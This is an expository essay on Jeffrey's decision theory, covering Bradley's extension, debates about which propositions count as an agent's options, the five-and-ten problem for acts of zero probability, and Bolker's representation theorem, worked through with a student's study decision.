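Bradley thinks that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are complementary, and in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* he extends Jeffrey's algebra to include both. He adds prospects of the form "if X, then C" and treats a Savage act as a conjunction of them. If exactly one of X₁, …, Xₙ is true, the desirability of the prospect of C₁ if X₁, C₂ if X₂, and so on is

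Σ P(Xᵢ) × des(Xᵢ and Cᵢ)

which is close to Savage's formula. An ordinary proposition still gets its value from Jeffrey's formula. Because each entry is the value of the state and the outcome together, lemonade can be better in hot weather, and Bradley doesn't need state neutrality.

Jeffrey also leaves contradictory acts out of the preference ranking. In his algebra, "if the weekend is cold, I drink lemonade in hot weather" is equivalent to the impossible proposition, which he doesn't rank. He therefore can't accept Savage's assumption that every function from states to outcomes is an act.

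Bradley requires the agent's confidence in "if X, then Y" to equal P(Y given X), a principle named after Ernst Adams, so his conditionals are not material conditionals. David Lewis and others proved that ordinary propositions can't meet this requirement except in trivial cases. Bradley therefore denies that conditionals obey Boolean logic. On his account they are not sets of worlds, so Schwarz's problem with overlapping sets doesn't arise in the same form.

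Preferences over this larger set of prospects determine a unique probability function, as in Savage's theory. This result requires a condition that Bradley calls mitigation and admits is far from weak. For any two prospects, some circumstance must make the first exactly as desirable as the second. Joyce objects to a similar assumption in a theory of Fishburn's by challenging readers to think of an act they would rather perform if an asteroid were about to destroy all life on earth than if there were going to be a thousand years of peace. Bradley replies that his condition only serves to make the theorem easier to prove, but someone could say much the same about Savage's constant acts.

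The larger algebra also doesn't tell the student which formula to use for her decision. Consider the prospect "if she passes, she will have studied, and if she fails, she will have studied". On her original scale, Bradley's formula for conditionals gives it a desirability of 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × (−2) = 3.5, which is the state-by-state figure for studying, whereas "she studies" has a desirability of 6. Bradley's theory treats these as different prospects, though they may sound alike, so she still has to decide which of them she would be choosing.

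### An agent who is part of her world

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) defend Jeffrey's framework as the better model of an agent who belongs to the world she reasons about. They propose two requirements in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*. Under richness, the model should contain every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about herself. Under austerity, it should not make her rank anything she regards as impossible.

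Savage's theory meets neither requirement. It has no proposition "I choose this act" for the agent to have beliefs about. It also requires her to rank acts like one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she is sure that nothing could connect these events. In Jeffrey's theory, she can have a probability for "I will pick up the pen", or for what she will believe tomorrow. Jeffrey thought his theory's main virtue was that it doesn't rely on gambles or any other causal idea. His algebra of propositions can contain "it rains and there is a war" without containing any act by which rain would lead to war.

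Herrmann and colleagues defend a framework for describing beliefs and desires, which they distinguish from a rule for choosing. A causal decision theorist can also use Jeffrey's algebra and change only the probabilities with which she evaluates her acts. Herrmann and colleagues also say the framework doesn't solve every problem about agents who are part of their world.

One commenter on their post replies that Savage's theory can also be rich if we stretch its terms. A state could be whatever combines with an act to produce an outcome, even if it isn't a state of the external world. States could then include facts about the agent's own choices. But this would make the theory even less austere, because if "she studies" were part of a state, the Rectangular Field Assumption would require the student to rank functions that assign "not study and pass" to that state.

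Another objection is that things with probability zero can happen. A physicist may think that a constant of nature could have any value in some range, and give each exact value probability zero. Another commenter suggests that this problem can't arise in an atomless algebra of the kind Bolker uses, where only the impossible proposition has probability zero. Such an algebra can contain propositions that place the constant between two values, but none that gives its exact value. This keeps the theory austere, but a physicist can entertain the proposition that the constant has a particular exact value, so it's doubtful that the algebra is still rich.

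Austerity also limits what an agent can say about acts she has ruled out. Joyce points out that a student who is certain she will study in the library may still want to say that studying at home would have been better than not studying, perhaps to justify her decision. In Jeffrey's theory, neither alternative has a desirability any longer. Herrmann and colleagues reply that many such remarks are really about the future. Someone who enters one of two rooms and then learns that the other contained $100 may say that she should have chosen differently. If she will face similar choices again, her remark expresses what she has learned about them. They concede that not every such remark can be understood this way, and the student's comparison would make sense even if she were never going to take another exam.

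Jeffrey's framework lets the student have beliefs about her own conduct, but it leaves out her knowledge that she controls it. It treats "she studies" and "the exam is easy" alike, as propositions with a probability and a desirability, although only the first is up to her.

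## Which propositions count as options

Jeffrey's formula gives a value to every proposition the agent thinks possible, whether or not she can do anything about it. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought now to bring it about. To turn desirabilities into advice, we need a list of the agent's options, the propositions she is choosing between. Philosophers have written far less about what belongs on this list than about the formula, and *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, still calls work on the subject scarce.

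### Why "whatever she can make true" is too generous

In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey defines an act as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". But nobody can make just one proposition true, because making A true also makes true everything that follows from A, including "A or B" for any B.

For example, by not studying the student makes it true that she either doesn't study or passes. This rules out only one of her four worlds, the one where she studies and fails. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will study, and her chances of passing are still 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. Then

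des(not study or pass) = (0.72 × 8 + 0.03 × 10 + 0.07 × 0) / 0.82 = 7.39

If "she doesn't study or she passes" were an option, it would be her best one, better than studying, which is worth only 6. But she could carry it out by going out for the evening, which is worth 3. The proposition's value is high because she will probably study and pass, and she can't bring that about by going out. Savage's acts raised the same difficulty when we tried to represent them as conjunctions of conditionals.

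Jeffrey's definition also lets in propositions that are too specific. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines that you come across a shrub and wonder whether to try one of its berries. They are blueberries, but you think they might be tutsan berries, which are poisonous. If you eat one, you make it true that you eat a blueberry. The probability of poisoning given that you eat a blueberry is about zero, so eating a blueberry could look like the best option even if you were nearly sure that the berries were poisonous. "You eat a berry from this shrub" describes your option better because it leaves open which kind of berry it is.

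### The strongest propositions under her control

David Lewis proposed a stricter definition in 1981. On his account, a person's options form a partition, she can make any member of it true at will, and she can't make true anything more specific than a member. This excludes "she doesn't study or she passes", because "she doesn't study" is more specific and also in her power. Because the options form a partition, no two of them can both be true, so the theory can't recommend two things at once.

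However, requiring options to be as specific as possible means that they include facts the agent can't change. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, points out that if he raises his hand, he makes true the conjunction that he raises his hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This is more specific than "he raises his hand", so on Lewis's definition simply raising his hand isn't an option. All his options would have to include Caesar's crossing, and then they wouldn't form a partition, because none of them would cover the worlds where Caesar didn't cross. If raising his hand on a quiz show were a bet that Caesar crossed, that option would look like a certain win because it would include the right answer.

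Schwarz's repair was that no option may entail a fact outside the agent's control unless she is certain of that fact. He later withdrew it in *What are our options? (again)* because of cases like this one. Bob is looking at a button that is in fact a light switch, but he isn't sure that it is. He will win a prize if he presses it and it is a light switch, or if he leaves it alone and it isn't. By pressing it, he makes it true that he presses the button if and only if it is a light switch. Schwarz thought that his repair would count this proposition as an option, so Bob would have an option that guarantees him the prize.

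Taken literally, though, the repair is too strict. "Bob presses the button" entails "Bob presses the button or it is a light switch". The second proposition is true, Bob isn't certain of it, and he can't make it false, because he can't stop the button from being a light switch. The repair therefore rules out pressing the button, Bob's most obvious option.

A later formulation of Jeffrey's handles these cases better. He wrote that an option is, to a first approximation, a sentence that the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". By choosing, Bob can become sure that he presses the button, but not that he turns on a light. Schwarz gives the example of a blueberry and a poisonous berry that you can't tell apart. You are certain that you can eat the blueberry, since one of your two choices would do it, but neither choice would make you certain that you had eaten it. If we count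 only the strongest propositions that an agent can make herself sure of by choosing, we exclude the propositions about the blueberry and Caesar, as well as "she doesn't study or she passes".

This definition fails when the agent isn't sure that she will succeed. In Hedden's example, Jane comes to a raging creek while hiking. She is able to cross it, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts whether she can. "Jane crosses the creek" can't be an option, because its value leaves out the danger of trying and failing, which has probability zero given that she crosses. But it is hard to find an alternative that she could be certain of carrying out. Even the student can't be absolutely certain that she will study if she chooses to, since she might fall ill on the way to her desk.

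### Trying

One response is to treat attempts as the options. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, considers someone who would rather go to a movie than stay home with a book. He can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The possible strike matters to his choice, but it doesn't affect the expected value of going to the movie, which is an average over cases in which he gets there. If the movie is worth 10, the book 6, and a wasted trip to the bus stop 0, then going to the movie is worth 10 but trying to go is worth only 5, so he should stay home and read.

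Treating attempts as options correctly counts the risk of failure among the outcomes. But Pollock argues that no action is certain to be available, and that someone may be unable even to try. He concludes that we should evaluate ordinary actions with a more complicated measure than expected value.

Trying is also too coarse a description for skilled action. Jeffrey described a marksman who aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. As Schwarz explains, the marksman is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different positions. He is trying to hit the target in nearly all of them, so "he tries to hit the target" doesn't distinguish a good choice from a bad one. The exact angles of his joints would, but he doesn't know them.

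### Deciding

Hedden argues that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. More exactly, they are a complete set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she decides now to do such-and-such", each of which she is able to make true. He arrives at this view from three requirements:

- If something is an option for you, you are able to do it.
- If something is an option for you, you believe that you are able to do it.
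- Anyone with the same beliefs and desires as you has the same options.

The last requirement comes from a variation on Jane's story, in which a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires is too weak to cross her own creek. Neither woman can tell which twin she is, so Hedden thinks it would be wrong to advise one to cross and the other to turn back. Decisions seem to satisfy all three requirements because what you can decide depends on your state of mind. For instance, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that you can decide to do anything unless you believe you would fail to carry out the decision.

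Hedden's view gets Jane's case right because the value of deciding to cross includes the danger of being swept away. The view also takes account of the effects of the decision itself. In another of his examples, you would like to skip church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to skip it and forgives those who oversleep. Staying home might have a high expected utility because you would probably be doing so by accident, but deciding to stay home, which is what you can do now, has a low one.

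But a person may also fail to make a decision. Schwarz imagines that you suspect a demon is watching your brain, ready to strike you down if it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. This seems to be a reason not to decide to turn left. Yet if you do decide to, the demon can't have stopped you, so the probability that it strikes you, given your decision, is zero. Jeffrey's formula leaves out the demon for the same reason it left out Jane's chance of drowning. Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory to people who have full control over their decisions, but he worries that this may also exclude people who merely suspect that they don't.

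### What she is able to do

Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020) argues that Hedden's first and third requirements can't both be right. Whatever your state of mind, someone in the same state could be about to be hit by a bus, with no time even to make a decision. By the first requirement, that person has no options. By the third, you have the same options as that person, so you have none either. The same argument applies to everyone at every moment, so if both requirements were right, nobody would ever have any options. Koon keeps the first and rejects the third, because without the first we could blame people for failing to do things they couldn't do, such as curing cancer.

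Hedden's reply to cases involving demons is that the requirements of rationality don't apply to someone whose decisions a demon is waiting to block. Koon's counterexample is a gambler who thinks he can decide to invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him if he were about to decide to jump, but doesn't care about his finances. He buys the lottery tickets. It would be odd to say that nobody can criticize him for this because the angel was watching, since the angel only left him with one fewer option than he thought he had.

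Once options depend on facts outside the mind, they no longer have to be mental acts. Koon proposes that an option specifies exactly what the agent will do, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty under her conscious control. No two such options can both be true, and there is only one way to draw up the list. Koon admits that the list would be extremely long, though a full list of possible decisions would be too.

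This view has trouble with a case in which someone isn't sure she can move. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she is paralyzed. Being paralyzed has a value of −1,000, and the nuisance of raising her arm has a value of −1. If she raises her arm, she isn't paralyzed, so raising it has a value of −1. If she doesn't, the chance that she is paralyzed is at least 1%, so not raising it has a value of −10 or less. Jeffrey's formula therefore favors raising her arm. But as Schwarz says of a similar case, wanting not to be paralyzed is no reason to raise your arms.

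### Options without certainty

Jeffrey also proposed a different view, on which choosing gives new probabilities to several propositions at once without making the agent certain of anything. Eating a berry might give a high probability to eating a blueberry, a lower one to eating a tutsan berry, and a tiny one to something unexpected, such as being struck by lightning. In his later restatement of the theory, Jeffrey says that describing definite acts as options is shorthand for describing options that give those acts probabilities near 1.

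Schwarz thinks there is something right about this, but asks where the probabilities come from. His example is a robot that sends its motors a command to move left. The command might give it an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying where it is. If the robot learns that the floor is probably slippery, both probabilities might become 50%, so its options depend on what it believes about the floor.

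Schwarz's solution is to assign probabilities to a label for each command as well. The labels are the options, and the robot learns from experience how likely each movement is given each label. A label doesn't imply anything about muscles, floors or berries, so an agent can be certain of having chosen it and still allow for failure. The person who might be paralyzed can choose the label that usually raises her arm without making paralysis any less likely. The marksman can also have thousands of labels without knowing anything about the angles of his joints.

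The drawback is that these labels aren't propositions in Jeffrey's sense, since they don't describe ways the world might be. Schwarz thinks ordinary descriptions are usually good enough in practice, because allowing for remote possibilities of failure rarely changes which option is best. So we can keep treating "study" and "not study" as the student's options, provided she is nearly certain to do what she chooses.

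### How finely to divide the options

We saw that dividing studying into cases doesn't change its value. But if we treat the cases as separate options, we can change which option is best. Suppose that if the student studies, she is now much more likely to do it in front of the television, with probability 5/6, than in the library, with probability 1/6. Studying in the library is still worth 7, and studying in front of the television is still worth 1, so

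des(study) = 1/6 × 7 + 5/6 × 1 = 2

Suppose a student values studying in the library at 7, studying in front of the television at 1, and not studying at 3. If her options are "study" and "not study", the value of studying is the average of 7 and 1, weighted by how likely she thinks each place is. Here that average is below 3, so she should not study. If her options are "study in the library", "study in front of the television" and "not study", she should study in the library, even though her beliefs and desires are the same.

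The right list of options depends on what she can now settle by choosing. If deciding to go to the library would get her there, going there belongs on the list, and studying on the sofa is just a bad habit she can predict. But suppose that five times out of six when she sets out for the library, she meets a friend and ends up studying in front of the friend's television. Then the most she can choose is to set out, which is worth 2, and she should not study after all.

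Hedden discusses a version of this problem in which an editor invites a professor to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it. The professor is able to write it but believes that after accepting he would put it off forever. If his options are to accept or decline, he ought to decline. If they are to accept and write, to accept and not write, or to decline, it seems he ought to accept and write, which is incompatible with declining.

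Hedden says that the professor's only options are his present decisions, and that he ought to decline because any decision to accept would probably end with no article. This may seem to excuse him too easily, but Hedden replies that we can still criticize him for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that he is, even though declining is the right decision given what he believes.

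### Why "A or B" never beats the better of the two

Suppose that the library and the television are both on the student's list, and someone adds "study" as a further option. In Jeffrey's theory, this does no harm. Let A and B be incompatible, with A at least as desirable as B, and let w be the probability of A given "A or B". By the desirability axiom,

des(A or B) = w × des(A) + (1 − w) × des(B)

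Replacing des(B) with des(A) turns the right-hand side into des(A) and can't lower it, so "A or B" is never worth more than A. It can be worth as much only if A and B are equally desirable or B has probability zero. "Study" gets 2, between the library's 7 and the television's 1, so adding it to the list doesn't change the best choice, but leaving out the library does. Schwarz reports an argument by the philosopher Howard Sobel that in evidential decision theory, but not in causal decision theory, a disjunctive option can be best only if all of its disjuncts are.

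The proof requires A and B to be incompatible. If three equally probable worlds are worth 10, 10 and −10, and A consists of the first and third while B consists of the second and third, then A and B are each worth 0. But "A or B" contains all three worlds and is worth 10/3, because the world worth −10 counts in both A and B but only once in "A or B". Options that form a partition, as Lewis required, can't overlap in this way.

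The result also doesn't help if the agent can't choose the better disjunct. "She doesn't study or she passes" was worth 7.39, more than either of the student's options. It splits into "she doesn't study", worth 3, and "she studies and passes", worth 8. The disjunction is worth less than 8, as the proof requires, but she can't choose to study and pass.

### Acts she is certain she won't perform

Jeffrey's formula requires each option to have a positive probability. Studying keeps its desirability of 6 however unlikely the student thinks she is to study, as long as her chance of passing if she studies stays the same. But if she is certain that she won't study, the formula divides zero by zero, and the desirability of studying is undefined.

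*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, where the right choice is obvious. You can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and you care only about how much money you get. Suppose you are certain that you will take the $5. Taking the $5 is then worth 5, and taking the $10 has no defined value. If you choose the best option that has a value, you take the $5, and your prediction is correct. If you had been certain that you would take the $10, you would have taken it and been correct too.

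Demski and Garrabrant show that a program that uses proofs instead of probabilities can make the same mistake. The program has access to its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. For example, it takes the $5 if it proves "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

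1. Suppose that S has a proof and the program finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this too.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
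5. S is therefore provable, and a program with enough time finds the proof and takes the $5.

A program that checks short proofs first and compares the first amounts it proves takes the $10 in this simple case. But if the situation is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be a misleading one like the proof of S.

Jeffrey's theory leaves acts of probability zero out of the ranking. This makes sense if the agent becomes certain of what she will do only by making up her mind. Once deliberation has brought the probability of studying down to zero, the student no longer needs to know the value of studying. But leaving such acts out doesn't help someone who is certain before she has compared her options. She can take the $10, and leaving it off her list would lose her $5.

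Another remedy is to require that she never be certain what she will do. Even if P(study) is only one in a million, the formula then gives studying a value. But that value depends on what she thinks would be true if she studied. Suppose she thinks that she would study only if she panicked, and that her chance of passing would then be 0.1. Studying would be worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1, which is less than the 3 for not studying. She will keep not studying and never find out that she would have done well if she had studied calmly. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent always takes the left path because it thinks that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane.

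The agent can avoid this by sometimes choosing at random, so that it sees what happens when it takes each option. It must be unable to predict when it will do so, or it could treat its experiments as special cases and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Even then, an act can have different consequences when it happens rarely and at random. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone interviewing for a job as a security guard with an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire someone with a settled willingness to steal.

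A third possibility is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Some philosophers, following Karl Popper, treat P(B given A) as basic, so it can have a value even when P(A) is zero. The student can then be certain that she won't study and still think her chance of passing would be 0.8 if she did, so studying keeps its value of 6. This approach gives every option a value, but not necessarily a reasonable one, because when P(study) is zero, her unconditional probabilities no longer determine her chance of passing if she studies. She could just as consistently set that chance at 0.1, in which case studying is worth −1. Similarly, someone who is certain she will take the $5 could also be certain that she would get nothing if she took the $10.

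Demski and Garrabrant point out that people have no trouble taking the $10, even when they know that they will. If you asked such a person what would happen if she took the $5, she might say that she would have to be blind. This prediction is absurd but harmless, because she still expects taking the $5 to turn out badly. If she were instead certain of taking the $5 and thought that only blindness could make her take the $10, her prediction would cost her $5.

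## Bolker's axioms and the representation theorem

So far we have given the student a probability and a utility for each of her worlds, then calculated how desirable every other proposition was to her. Most people have no such numbers to report, but they can often say which of two pieces of news they would rather hear. Suppose we know only how someone ranks propositions. Could Jeffrey's formula produce that ranking from some probabilities and utilities?

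Bolker's representation theorem says that a preference ranking can be represented by conditional expected utility if it satisfies certain axioms. He proved it in his 1965 dissertation and published the proof in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey writes that the theorem predated his book, *The Logic of Decision*, and made it possible.

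### The propositions she ranks

Bolker's agent ranks every proposition in a Boolean algebra except the impossible one. The algebra has to be complete, meaning that for any collection of mutually incompatible propositions, even an infinite one, it contains the proposition that one of them is true. It also has to be atomless, meaning that every possible proposition splits into smaller possible ones.

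The student's algebra of sixteen propositions is not atomless, because nothing in it divides "study and pass". She could divide it by tossing a coin, which would give "study, pass and get heads" and "study, pass and get tails". A second toss would divide each part again, and so on without end.

An atomless algebra contains no proposition that is true in only one world, because such a proposition can't be split. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp, and how bad it would be to swim and get cramp depends on how likely you think you would then be to drown. In Bolker's version of the theory, every proposition in the ranking can be divided further in this way, so none has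 a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

### A complete and transitive ranking

The agent must be able to compare any two possible propositions. Her ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefer A to C. If you start with A, you should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then C plus a small sum for A. You then have A again, but less money.

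It is harder to argue that a rational person must be able to compare every pair of propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Much later work on Bolker's theorem aims to avoid this assumption.

### Averaging

Averaging requires that if A and B are incompatible and A ranks above B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B rank equally, "A or B" must rank equally with both. This is the part of the desirability axiom that we can state without numbers, and both rest on the idea that a prospect is never better or worse than every way it could come true.

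Averaging allows a mother with one sweet and two children to prefer tossing a coin to simply giving the sweet to either child, though this preference might look like a counterexample. "Ann gets the sweet or Ben gets it" is true however one of the children comes to get the sweet, so it doesn't describe a coin toss. If the mother cares about fairness, she can rank "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because her mother picked her" differently, because they are different propositions.

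Averaging does a similar job to Savage's sure-thing principle but is much weaker, because it only compares a disjunction with its own disjuncts. For example, the student's switch of tutors after her aunt's promise violates the sure-thing principle if the events are "pass" and "fail", but her ranking satisfies averaging both before and after the promise. Before the promise, hiring the strict tutor was worth 3.2, which is between 0 for failing with him and 4 for passing with him. After the promise, it was worth 8, which is between 0 for failing and 10 for passing.

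Broome makes a similar comparison with the independence axiom, a relative of the sure-thing principle that appears in other versions of expected utility theory. That axiom applies to gambles that mix two prospects in any proportions. In Jeffrey's algebra we can't choose the proportions, because A and B keep their own probabilities when we combine them into "A or B".

Averaging also implies that no proposition in the ranking has probability zero. If B did, "A or B" would have the same desirability as A, so it couldn't rank strictly between A and B. Bolker therefore leaves out any proposition that the agent gives probability zero. Broome accepts this for one person but points out that it becomes a real assumption when we compare several people over the same propositions, since they must then agree about which ones have probability zero.

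### Impartiality

Konek (2024), in *Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation*, explains the next axiom with an example in which you draw a ball that is blue, red, green or brown. You win nothing if it is blue or red and £100 if it is green or brown, and you care only about the money.

Suppose you win £100 if a ball is green and nothing if it is blue or red. Learning that the ball is "blue or green" is better news than learning that it is "red or green" if blue is less probable than red. For example, if blue has probability 0.1, red 0.3 and green 0.2, "blue or green" is worth £20 / 0.3, or about £67, and "red or green" is worth £20 / 0.5 = £40. The two are equally good news only if blue and red are equally probable.

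With brown in place of green, "blue or brown" and "red or brown" must also be equally good news if blue and red are equally probable, because they differ only in which losing colour they include. Impartiality requires the two comparisons to agree. In general, suppose that A and B are incompatible and rank equally, and that "A or C" ranks equally with "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and ranks differently from them. Then "A or D" must rank equally with "B or D" for every D incompatible with both.

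C has to differ in rank from A and B because otherwise the comparison would not depend on how probable A and B are. If yellow balls also paid nothing, "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow" would both be worth nothing, however probable blue and red were.

Any ranking that comes from Jeffrey's formula satisfies impartiality. We can rearrange the desirability axiom to give

des(A or C) = des(A) + [P(C) / (P(A) + P(C))] × [des(C) − des(A)]

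If des(A) = des(B) and des(C) is different, then "A or C" and "B or C" can have the same desirability only if P(A) = P(B). If the probabilities are equal, the two disjunctions still have the same desirability when another proposition D replaces C.

Broome compares impartiality to Savage's P4, the axiom that someone's preference between betting on two events doesn't depend on the prize. In Jeffrey's theory we can't attach prizes to events, so we compare the probabilities of two equally ranked propositions by taking the disjunction of each with a third.

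### Continuity

The last axiom rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If a sequence of propositions shrinks or grows towards A, and A ranks strictly between B and C, then from some point onwards every proposition in the sequence also ranks strictly between B and C.

For example, consider the proposition that the student either passes, or fails and then gets heads n times in a row with a fair coin. As n increases, this proposition shrinks towards "she passes", which is worth 8.55 on her original scale and so ranks above "she studies", which is worth 6. The proposition is worth 5.94 when n is 1, which ranks it below studying, and 7.02 when n is 2, which ranks it above. Continuity requires that some n be large enough to rank the proposition above studying, however bad it would be to fail.

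Someone with an absolute moral prohibition might violate this axiom. Suppose she ranks every proposition that leaves a chance, however small, of her killing an innocent person below every proposition that leaves none. The disjunction of a good proposition with "she kills an innocent person and a coin lands heads n times in a row" then stays at the bottom of her ranking for every n, although it approaches the good proposition as n grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such a view is hard to apply in ordinary life, since many acts carry a tiny risk of killing someone.

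### The theorem

Suppose a ranking satisfies all these axioms on a complete atomless algebra. Bolker's theorem guarantees that there are a probability function P and a signed measure M such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when

M(A) / P(A) ≥ M(B) / P(B)

A signed measure M is additive like a probability, so M(A or B) = M(A) + M(B) when A and B are incompatible, but it can take negative values. The desirability of A is M(A) / P(A).

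We have already calculated M for the student. It is the column headed "sum of contributions" in her table, where studying had 3.0 and not studying had 1.5. Each has probability 0.5, so their desirabilities are 6 and 3. The desirability axiom follows from the fact that M and P are both additive:

des(A or B) = [M(A) + M(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)] = [P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The full proof is technical, but Bolker (2000), in *An Existence Theorem for the Logic of Decision*, explains the idea behind it with what he calls the jeffrey function. For a number x and a proposition A, it is

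J(x, A) = x × P(A) − M(A)

For the student, J(x, study) = 0.5x − 3 and J(x, not study) = 0.5x − 1.5. The first is zero when x is 6, the desirability of studying, and the second when x is 3, the desirability of not studying. Their sum, x − 4.5, is zero when x is 4.5, the desirability of the tautology. In general, J(x, A) is negative if A is worth more than x, positive if A is worth less, and zero if they are equal.

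The proof works in the opposite direction, from the ranking to the function:

1. Attach a number x to each level of the ranking, with higher numbers for better levels.

2. Averaging and continuity guarantee that for each level x there is a signed measure that is negative on the propositions above that level, positive on those below it, and zero on those at it. Averaging fits with this because if two incompatible propositions both rank above x, then so does their disjunction, just as two negative numbers have a negative sum.

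3. This gives one measure for each level, and the measures at different levels might have little to do with each other.

4. Bolker proves that a ranking is impartial if and only if all these measures are combinations of just two. We can then choose P and M so that the measure at level x is x × P − M.

5. The level of A is the x at which x × P(A) − M(A) = 0, which is M(A) / P(A).

Utilities of single worlds don't appear in the ranking, but we can recover them from P and M. The utility function is the amount of M per unit of probability as we narrow down the possibilities.

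### Reading probabilities off desirabilities

Once we have desirabilities, we can calculate how probable the agent thinks one proposition is compared with another. Let A and B be incompatible. In its product form, the desirability axiom is

[P(A) + P(B)] × des(A or B) = P(A) des(A) + P(B) des(B)

Collecting the terms in P(A) on one side and those in P(B) on the other gives

P(A) × [des(A or B) − des(A)] = P(B) × [des(B) − des(A or B)]

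and therefore

P(A) / P(B) = [des(B) − des(A or B)] / [des(A or B) − des(A)]

"A or B" lies closer to whichever of the two is more probable, as the balance point of a seesaw lies closer to the heavier child. For the student, let A be "study" and B "not study", so that "A or B" is the tautology. Their desirabilities are 6, 3 and 4.5, so

P(study) / P(not study) = (3 − 4.5) / (4.5 − 6) = 1

and she thinks she is as likely to study as not. When she was 90% sure of studying, the tautology was worth 5.7. The ratio was then (3 − 5.7) / (5.7 − 6) = 9, as it should be for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

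Earlier we calculated a probability from a proposition and its negation, but this formula applies to any two incompatible propositions that differ in desirability. "Study and fail" is worth −2, "not study and pass" is worth 10, and their disjunction is worth 5.2. The ratio of their probabilities is (10 − 5.2) / (5.2 + 2), or 2/3, which agrees with their values of 0.10 and 0.15. She is therefore more confident of passing than of studying, because passing and studying differ only in these two worlds.

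If A and B are equally desirable, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so we have to compare each of them with a third proposition. For example, blue and red are both worth nothing. With the probabilities above, "blue or green" is worth about £67, which makes blue half as probable as green. "Red or green" is worth £40, which makes red one and a half times as probable as green. So red is three times as probable as blue. If brown has the remaining probability of 0.4, we can use it in place of green. "Blue or brown" is then worth £80 and "red or brown" about £57, which again makes red three times as probable as blue.

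All these calculations start from numerical desirabilities, which a ranking does not provide. The impartiality test can establish from the ranking alone that two equally ranked propositions are equally probable, but more than one pair of probability and desirability functions may fit the ranking.

### Jeffrey's admission about impartiality

Joyce calls Bolker's result the "gold standard" among representation theorems. Its weak point is the impartiality axiom. Jeffrey wrote in 1965 that "the axiom is there because we need it", and that it is justified by our prior belief in the result we want to derive from it.

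The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a better defense. Suppose you are indifferent between A and B, and C is better than both. If you are also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", you must think A and B equally probable. Otherwise you would prefer the disjunction with the less probable of the two, since it gives you a better chance of C. And if A and B are equally probable, they remain so when we replace C with something else.

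Broome objects that explanations of this kind assume that people value a disjunction at the probability-weighted average of its disjuncts' values, which is what the axioms were supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same problem, because we can justify it only by assuming that people value gambles at their expected utility. So circularity is no reason to prefer Savage's theory to Jeffrey's. But neither theory shows someone who doesn't already think in terms of expected utility that she should.

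In notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker compares impartiality to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Jeffrey was proud that his theory didn't rely on gambles. If Bolker is right, impartiality brings back one function of gambles in Savage's theory, which is to give "equally probable" a meaning that doesn't depend on what is at stake. Decision theorists might learn to do without impartiality, as geometers learned to do without the parallel postulate.

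### Rankings that average but aren't impartial

An agent can satisfy averaging but not impartiality. Suppose she values a set of colours at the weighted average of what they pay. She gives blue and green a weight of 1 each and brown a weight of 3, but if the proposition she is considering is worth x pounds to her, she gives red a weight of x / 60. For instance, "red or green" is worth about £53.1 to her, because red then has a weight of 0.885 and 100 / 1.885 is about 53.1.

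| | joined with green | joined with brown |
|---|---|---|
| blue | £50 | £75 |
| red | £53.1 | £71.6 |

No probabilities fit these values. She prefers "red or green" to "blue or green", as if red were less probable than blue, but she prefers "blue or brown" to "red or brown", as if red were more probable. The measures that describe the levels of her ranking are combinations of three measures, whereas an impartial ranking needs only two.

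Someone might defend her as cautious rather than irrational, because a chance of getting nothing matters more to her when she stands to gain more. A defender of impartiality will reply that her weights can't be degrees of belief, because how likely red is has nothing to do with what the other colours pay. That seems right to me, but it means impartiality reflects a view about belief as well as preference.

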